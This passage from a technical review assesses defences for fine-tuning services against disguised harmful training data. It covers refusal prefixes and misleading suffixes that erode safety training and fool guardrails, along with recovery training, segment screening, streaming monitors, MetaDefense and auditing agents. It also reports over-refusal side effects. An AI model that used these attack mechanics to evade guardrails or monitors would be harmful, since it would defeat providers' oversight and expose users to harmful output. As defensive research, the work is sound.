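| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Recovery training made harmful fine-tuning less effective, but the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Combining it with the constrained loss did not consistently improve results on the harmful datasets.

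The results for harmless data look much better but may be misleading. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma model on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. After only 50 steps, its refusal rate following 100 harmful tokens dropped from 90% to 10%.

The two findings are compatible, because Qi and colleagues asked harmful questions directly, and a model can pass that test just by refusing at the start. Harmless fine-tuning can apparently remove a model's ability to resume refusing partway through a response while leaving its initial refusals intact. To check whether that ability survives fine-tuning, a provider therefore has to have the model continue responses that have already turned harmful.

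### The route from a refusal to a harmful answer

A benign prefix raises the chance that the model produces harmful content after first refusing, which is the second route in the earlier calculation. That chance is roughly the probability that the model starts a harmful answer after refusing, multiplied by the probability that it then finishes the answer. An early-token defence changes neither probability, but recovery training should make the model less likely to finish.

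If a harmful answer has ten sentences and the model has a 30% chance of resuming its refusal after each one, it would finish only about 3% of the harmful answers it starts. Even if disguised training data made the model start a harmful answer after 90% of its refusals, fewer than 3% of those refusals would be followed by a complete harmful answer. The user would still get the first few sentences, so this training reduces the harm without eliminating it.

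In the original recovery examples, the harmful text comes first, so they don't quite match this situation. Lyu and colleagues tested the difference by making Llama-2-7B-Chat continue from harmful passages placed either at the start of a response or partway through a refusal. They compared three kinds of additional safety training. The table gives attack success rates for passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

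| Additional training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | After a refusal, 25 tokens | After a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from harm within a refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on harmful starts helps in both cases, but much less when the harmful text follows a refusal. The third method trains on that case directly. For each refusal, it considers 32 random points where harmful text could begin. At each point, it takes the current model's average log probability per token for the harmful continuation and subtracts that for the likeliest of four short refusals. It then trains the model to resume refusing from the worst point, the one with the largest difference.

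The method also worked well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, although the Gemma model became somewhat worse at recovering from harmful starts. This looks like the most relevant kind of recovery training for a provider worried about benign prefixes, but the experiments did not test whether its effects survive later fine-tuning.

### How disguised data could wear recovery away

A disguised training example teaches the opposite of a recovery example. It moves from refusal to harm, and because the ordinary loss covers every harmful token, each one trains the model to continue the harmful answer. Adding a closing refusal as a misleading suffix doesn't help, because the model learns to refuse only after it has given the whole answer.

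Ordinary fine-tuning also pushes hardest where recovery training has had the most effect. When fine-tuning on a harmful answer, training pushes up the next token's raw score with a strength equal to one minus the token's probability. If recovery training has lowered the probability of a harmful token partway through the answer from 0.5 to 0.05, the strength rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The first updates from the customer's data may therefore undo recovery quickly, much as they undo an opening refusal.

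In the ten-sentence example, if the model's chance of recovering fell from 30% to 5% per sentence, it would finish about 60% of the harmful answers it starts. If it still started a harmful answer after 90% of its refusals, 54% of its refusals would lead to a complete harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues did not test recovery training against disguised data. Combining it with the constrained loss would probably work much less well on such data than the table suggests, because a benign prefix makes the constraint on the opening almost useless. The 55.2% they measured with the ordinary loss is a better guide, but it may be too optimistic, since their harmful examples did not train the model to refuse and then answer.

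Recovery training should be more useful with a penalty that covers the whole response, such as the one in STAR-DSS. In the simplified two-token case, suppose a harmful passage has a safety score of 0.05 and the penalty scale is 0.5. If the reference model gives the next harmful token a probability of 50%, the tuned model settles at about 55%. If recovery training has lowered the reference model's probability to 5%, the tuned model settles at about 12%. The penalty would then help preserve recovery throughout the customer's training. This combination seems well worth testing on data with a benign prefix.

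### Later methods for refusing at any point

Most successors to recovery training focus on attacks at generation time. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in a model's internal states that accompanies refusal. They then trained the model to refuse after harmful openings even when this pattern was removed at random layers and tokens. This cut attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. The paper explicitly excludes fine-tuning attacks, so that figure is no reason to expect the protection to survive a customer's fine-tuning job.

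*ShallowDefend* uses shallow safety instead of trying to deepen it. The model assesses what the user wants, then writes an explicit decision to comply or refuse before replying. Reinforcement learning rewards the correct decision. In conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns, the method raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

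These tests are only indirectly relevant to disguised training data. A decision to refuse still comes at the start of the response, and a customer's data could teach the model to answer despite it. But software can detect such a decision far more easily than an ordinary refusal. A provider could end the response whenever the model decides to refuse, and use an early-token defence to keep fine-tuning from changing the decisions. The provider would have to check that this still works when the customer's examples contain no assessments or decisions.

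Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, began much earlier, during pretraining, when a model first learns from a large body of text. They inserted a short safety label after each passage of up to about 100 words and ended the text after any unsafe label, so the model learns to stop there. The later instruction training uses the same labels and also starts each response with a label for the user's request.

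They then fine-tuned their 1.7-billion-parameter model on openly harmful examples. Its attack success rate was 7%, compared with over 75% for a similar model trained without labels. Both models' instruction data seems to have included recovery examples. If so, this is further evidence that the effect of such examples does not last by itself. When the researchers introduced the labels only after pretraining, harmful fine-tuning quickly erased them.

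The 7% rate depends on two measures. The provider mixes around 30 of its own instruction examples into the customer's data and makes every response start with the token that opens a safety label. Without these measures, the rate was 79.5%. A company that hosts the tuned model can use both, so the lower figure is the relevant one for a fine-tuning service.

Still, the provider forces a label only at the start, where the model assesses the request. The model has to write later labels itself, and a customer's disguised examples would train it to go from a refusal to a harmful answer without writing any. Forcing a label after every passage could help, but would require some extra computation.

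Zhang and colleagues do something similar without retraining the model. At regular intervals they insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn, which prompts it to reconsider. In one version the model then writes up to 20 more tokens, and the system stops the response if these contain a refusal. This could work unusually well against a benign prefix, because a model trained on such data still tends to open its responses to harmful requests with a refusal. The method lacks this advantage against a misleading suffix, because a model trained on that data does not keep the tendency.

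The other version uses a simple classifier instead of relying on the model to refuse. The classifier reads the model's internal state at the inserted marker and stops the response if the state indicates harm. After openly harmful fine-tuning, it still stopped about 90% of harmful continuations on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2. The internal signal of harm therefore seems to survive fine-tuning better than the behaviour that recovery training adds. The fine-tuning was fairly mild, though, with a learning rate a tenth of that used in a similar test in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

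### Other evidence on hardening models in advance

That paper used classifiers of a model's internal states to guide safety training, then tested whether the added safety would last. Fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed it, even when all of them were harmless.

*HARC* (2026) strengthens the connection between a model's internal signals for harm and refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, its protection disappeared after roughly 160 harmful examples, about as fast as with ordinary safety training. The paper attributes this to the method changing only a small part of the model's internal state, which also limits side effects on normal use. An older method that redirects harmful internal states gave partial protection until about 400 examples. Another kept the attack success rate at zero throughout, but only because the model refused nearly everything.

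Removing harmful text from the pretraining data doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues built an artificial medical world in which they could control what a small model learned. A model trained without instructions for causing harm inferred them from harmless facts, and gave them in 43.2% of cases after harmless fine-tuning. With safety labels added to the same filtered data, the rate was 2.2%.

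Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that hardening models in advance did not reliably protect them against determined adaptation. Their tests were mostly on image models, with some on language models.

A provider can also repeat the training to refuse at later positions after the customer's fine-tuning job, when the customer can no longer change the weights. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* tried this on models that had lost safety through fine-tuning for ordinary tasks. The repaired models did much better than those with other protections, but attacks using harmful openings still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

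## Screening data, monitoring output and testing the tuned model

None of the training methods so far stops every disguised upload, so a provider also needs checks that work however it trains the model. It can screen the data before training, monitor what the tuned model writes for users, and test the model before release.

### Screening in segments

Instead of relying on one verdict at the end, a provider could compute the partial scores that STAR-DSS uses, $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and reject an example if any of them is too low:

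$$\text{reject if } \min_k s_k < 0.5.$$

Because a suffix can't change earlier scores, this rule rejects every example that the guardrail would have rejected without the suffix, as long as one check falls exactly where the harmful answer ends. With a check there, Granite Guardian-3.1-2B would miss at most 3% of PureBad whatever the suffix, compared with 34% when it scores whole responses that end with the assurance. Scoring after every token guarantees that check. With five-token chunks, the last check before the suffix could come up to four tokens early, which should rarely matter.

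A benign prefix, by contrast, is already present when the guardrail scores the harmful text, so it may still influence the verdict. The rule rejects at least as many prefixed examples as ordinary screening would, because the last partial score is the score for the whole response. Peng and colleagues report no test of partial scores as a filter. Such a test would take little compute, and the filter is simpler than STAR-DSS.

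The main drawback is false alarms, because the guardrail checks each response many times. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe text at each of 16 independent checks, it would reject about 15% of safe responses. *SentGuard* suggests that the problem can be much worse. It ran several guardrails after every sentence of the responses in its own test set, StreamSafe, which include the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

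| Guardrail | Unsafe responses flagged within six sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 99.8% | About 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 90.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 77.9% | 27.1% |
| WildGuard-7B | 93.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.7% | 59.4% |

(SentGuard's false-alarm figure follows from its published average over five test sets.)

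Llama Guard 3 8B did well on complete StreamSafe responses, with an F1 score of 91.8 out of 100. Missed cases and false alarms both lower F1, so most of the guardrail's false alarms in the table must come from judging unfinished text. When a model reasons about a harmful request before declining it, the unfinished response probably looks unsafe.

SentGuard had an advantage here because its training data came from the same collection. On BeaverTails, an older public dataset, it flagged 83.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, barely more than WildGuard's 82.5%. But it wrongly flagged only 7.9% of safe responses, compared with 23.8% for WildGuard. A provider that wants to screen in segments should therefore choose a guardrail trained on partial text. The provider could also require two unsafe verdicts in a row, as Kavumba and colleagues do in most of their tests, though this slightly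 weakens the guarantee against suffixes.

### Combining guardrails from two families

A provider can also run two guardrails on each whole response and reject whatever either one flags, so a harmful example gets through only if both miss it. With the assurance added, Granite Guardian-3.1-2B missed 34% of the harmful examples and Llama Guard-3-8B missed 19%, so together they would miss at most 19%.

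The exact figure depends on how far the errors overlap:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{Llama Guard misses}) \times P(\text{Granite misses} \mid \text{Llama Guard misses}).$$

If the errors were independent, the second factor would be 34% and the combined rate about 6.5%. If Granite missed 80% of the examples that Llama Guard missed, the rate would be about 15%. It could be as low as zero, if Granite caught all of those examples, or as high as 19%, if it caught none. The difference matters because the test model lost much more of its safety with 18% of PureBad in its training data than with 3%. Peng and colleagues publish only each guardrail's total, so the overlap is unknown.

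Other evidence suggests that guardrails often miss the same things. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four guardrails on 647 harmful requests, each written in three degrees of bluntness, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and only 15% of the softest. The paper concludes that the requests that got through were mostly ones every guardrail missed. It tested requests rather than responses with added text, so guardrails could have fewer misses in common on disguised training data.

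Feng and colleagues traced the influence of refusals on guardrails to imbalances in public training sets. Two guardrails from different developers could share that weakness if they were trained on the same set, so training data may be a better guide than developer to which guardrails share weaknesses.

Against suffixes, segment screening with Granite alone offers a better guarantee (3%) than whole-response screening with both guardrails (19%). The 3% also holds for any suffix, whereas the 19% applies only to the one that Peng and colleagues tested. Whole-response screening avoids the false alarms that come with partial scoring, but the two guardrails' own false alarms still add up. If one guardrail wrongly flags 4% of honest examples and the other 5%, the pair will flag between 5% and 9%.

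### False alarms on honest data

Harmless training files often contain text that resembles a disguise. A rule against refusals followed by more text would reject a bank's examples in which the assistant declines to recommend shares and then explains how shares work. A rule against repeated closing sentences would reject a clinic's examples if they all end with the same disclaimer. Wrongful rejection is a particular risk for customers who add refusals of harmful requests to keep their model safe. If a screen removes those refusals because the requests sound harmful, the tuned model will probably be less safe than if the provider had left the file unchanged.

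Guardrails also react to harmful-sounding words in harmless text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which measures this weakness, reports that its own guardrail missed only 3.3% of the harmful prompts in one difficult dataset but wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. Kavumba and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 4.5% to 7.1% for their Llama-based guardrails and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on harmless responses that share much of their wording with unsafe requests.

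Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset, including a passage about what death is. When they mixed ten examples designed to weaken a model's safety into 990 from HelpSteer, the tool flagged none of the ten.

False alarms limit how strict a provider's policy can be. If a guardrail wrongly flags one honest example in a thousand, a policy that stops the job after a single flag would stop about 39% of honest uploads with 500 examples. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, the policy would stop about 99% of them. Microsoft's severity threshold presumably keeps its false-alarm rate lower than this.

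A more practical rule might drop flagged examples and stop the job only if their share is unusually high. Granite Guardian still flagged 66% of PureBad with the assurance added, far above the rate for HelpSteer. The rule would therefore catch an entirely harmful upload, but not one that is 5% harmful.

### MetaDefense

*MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) describes a defence in which the tuned model checks each request and then its own response as it writes. Before any customer tunes the model, the provider trains it on 5,000 harmful requests and 5,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the harmful requests come with harmful answers and half with refusals. The model learns to output one word indicating whether a request, or a response cut off at a random point, is harmful.

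When a user sends a request, the system adds a short question about whether it is harmful and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers. If "harmful" is more likely, the user receives a refusal. Otherwise the model begins its response, and the system asks about the text so far after

$$k = \gamma \, P(\text{harmless})$$

tokens, where $\gamma$ is usually 32. A model that gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95 writes about 30 tokens before the next check, and one at 0.6 writes about 19. If a check finds harm, the system stops the response and adds a safety notice, although the user keeps what the model has already written.

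In the main tests, Jiang and Pan tuned three models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. They tried plain harmful requests and three kinds of disguise, most of which changed the wording of the prompt. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three customer tasks. Booster also hardens a model in advance, and in these tests Llama Guard checked its output.

| Model | Requests | Ordinary safety training | Booster and Llama Guard | MetaDefense |
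|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Plain | 38.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Most successful disguise | 78.2% | 29.5% | 7.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | Plain | 19.5% | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | Most successful disguise | 55.5% | 37.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Plain | 33.7% | 16.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Most successful disguise | 62.1% | 30.7% | 9.1% |

Accuracy on the customers' tasks was about the same as with ordinary safety training, or better. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the defence also cut the attack success rate after harmful tuning from 54.0% to 1.5%.

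Nearly all of this protection comes from checking the request. On Llama-2-7B with plain requests, the attack success rate was 1.4% with the request check alone, 25.1% with the check on partial responses alone, and 1.0% with both. This is encouraging for defence against response adaptation, because the attack leaves the prompts unchanged and the request check therefore has no disguised prompts to handle.

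Jiang and Pan also tested an attack close to response adaptation. They added two labels to each harmful training example, one before the request and one inside the response, that falsely described the text as harmless. The attack success rate on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct stayed between 0.1% and 0.2% on all three tasks, and task accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

They conclude that the defence recognises harm itself and doesn't depend on surface wording. The result is encouraging but doesn't fully establish that conclusion. The paper gives no attack success rate for a model without the defence on the same data, so it's unclear how much damage the labels could have done. It also doesn't separate the two checks in this test. If the request check stopped nearly everything, the experiment shows little about whether a label can mislead the check on partial responses.

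A more basic concern is that the customer's training changes the same weights that do the checking. Attack success rose only slightly with longer training, from 2.0% after 20 epochs to 2.4% after 100. But the data in that test targeted the model's answers, and the paper doesn't test data that targets the checks.

A separate classifier avoids this problem because the customer can't train it. In the same experiments, a classifier that checked only the request allowed fewer successful attacks than MetaDefense in eight of twelve comparisons. It needed 52.6 GB of memory in total, compared with 26.3 GB for MetaDefense. A provider that has enough memory should probably prefer the separate classifier.

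MetaDefense's request check wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of harmless requests. The harmless requests tested were maths problems, film reviews and news articles, so the rate could be much higher for a customer in medicine or computer security.

### Guardrails for streamed output

Most chat services show a response while the model is still writing it. A guardrail that checks only complete responses either delays them or lets users see harmful text before it can block it. The suffix can also mislead this kind of guardrail if the tuned model has learned to add it to its answers. A guardrail that checks the text as it streams can stop the response before the suffix appears.

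SentGuard checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Across five test sets, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Each check takes about 36 milliseconds. Because the model keeps writing during checks, the total delay was also 36 milliseconds at up to 160 tokens per second, and about 103 milliseconds at 320. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds to an average response.

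StreamGuard, the forecasting guardrail from Kavumba and colleagues, checks after every token. In the timing test described earlier, its largest version missed 4.9% of the unsafe responses entirely and reacted late to another 2.5%. Qwen3Guard's best version of the same size missed 7.9%. StreamGuard's one-billion-parameter version missed only 3.5%, but it was late more often than the largest version. The guardrails that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, which is less time than an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write one token.

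It isn't clear how well these results carry over to a model that refuses and then answers. In 91% of the responses in the timing test, the unsafe sentence was the first one. After a benign prefix, the guardrail has to change its verdict from safe to unsafe partway through the response, which this test hardly measures. A provider could test this by putting refusals in front of unsafe responses and recording how many sentences of harmful text get through.

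Some detectors read the model's internal states instead of its text. Kavumba and colleagues point out that such a detector depends on the model it was built for. In a fine-tuning service, every customer has different weights, so the provider would at least have to check the detector again after each job, whereas a text-only guardrail can serve all customers.

### Testing whole responses before release

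A release test that only searches responses for refusal phrases would pass a model that refuses and then gives full instructions. Some of these tests search the whole response, so they can also pass a model that gives the instructions first and refuses at the end.

Phrase searches are unreliable even on ordinary models. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), three people labelled 200 responses, and the phrase search matched the majority label in 80% of cases and found more refusals than the people did. Overcounting refusals makes a model look too cautious in a study of excessive refusal and safer than it is in a release test. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) adds a human review after the phrase search, which would catch such mistakes but is expensive for a service with thousands of customers.

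A full-response test checks whether the response gives the user the harmful information. The labelling rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) make this distinction well, although the researchers wrote them for harmless requests that sound harmful. A response counts as compliance if it provides what the user asked for, so a refusal followed by the requested instructions is compliance. A response that withholds the core information counts as a refusal, even when it seems helpful on the surface.

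The test must also let the model finish its responses, because cutting them off after 30 tokens to save money may leave only the benign prefix. The same suffix can mislead both the data screen and the judge, so the provider should use a different model for each and have the judge score the response in segments. The judge doesn't need to be especially fast here, so the provider can use a large general model.

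Because response adaptation needs no trigger, the test can be small. Peng and colleagues trained a model with a benign prefix and no defence, and it gave unsafe responses to 96% of the AdvBench requests. A full-response test with only 20 of those requests would almost certainly have caught it. Attacks that show up only under special conditions are harder to catch.

### Auditing the data and the model together

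For those cases, Egler and colleagues propose an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job before release. It can read the training data, question the model before and after tuning, and run HEx-PHI. It can also adapt HEx-PHI to what it found in the data, for example by adding a suspected trigger to each request. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

They ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4 and had it audit eight attacks and five harmless jobs 20 times each. All the jobs used OpenAI models. The table shows how often its audits detected the harmful jobs at two false-positive rates.

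| Tools | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and HEx-PHI | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and adapted HEx-PHI | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The above and a summary of all the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The above and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

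The headline detection rate of 56.2% at a false-positive rate of 1% is unreliable, because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools, so 1% means a single audit. Without the ability to run code, detection was 4.2% at the same false-positive rate, but at a 5% false-positive rate it was almost the same with or without that ability. One or two unusual audits of harmless jobs probably explain most of the gap at 1%. The results at 5% are a better guide, and they suggest that combining the data with tests of the model matters more than the exact choice of tools.

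One of the eight attacks produced a model that discusses safety and then answers anyway. The agent recognised this pattern in the training data and confirmed it by questioning the model, so this kind of audit can detect the behaviour that a benign prefix teaches. Egler and colleagues didn't test response adaptation, but openly harmful answers with added text should be easier to detect than most of the attacks they tested, since they chose attacks whose training examples look harmless individually.

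The agent also reads whatever the customer uploads, and text claiming that the content is harmless could influence it, as it does a guardrail. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract the agent, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed.

An audit with the basic tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning job. But if 100 of 100,000 jobs were malicious, at the headline rates the agent would flag about 56 of them along with 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. A provider should therefore treat a flag as a reason for closer review, not as grounds for blocking the customer. Repeating the audit may help. With access to the data and both models, an agent that reviewed ten earlier audits detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit.

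Some of the false positives were partly right. For example, the agent flagged a model tuned on Kashmiri text that sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though the model's answers were not very useful. The customer in such cases has done nothing wrong, but the provider may still want to repair the model before releasing it.

### When the customer holds the weights

Output checks work only while the provider runs the model. If the customer can download the weights, the provider can no longer stop a response, have the reference model write its opening, or withdraw the model after a complaint. The customer can also run the model without a streaming guardrail. Jiang and Pan state that MetaDefense requires the provider to control both the safety training and the system that generates responses.

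MetaDefense might make a downloaded model less safe. Its training data includes 2,500 harmful answers, which the model learns to write after the request or text is labelled "harmful". The system normally stops the output at that label, but a customer who runs the model without the system can let it continue. The paper doesn't measure how the model behaves with both checks switched off.

A provider that lets customers download the tuned model can still use the data screen, the release test and the audit, because all three happen before the customer receives anything. These checks can stop the provider from handing over a model that its own training made harmful. However, the customer can still tune the downloaded model again in private, with harmful data that needs no disguise.
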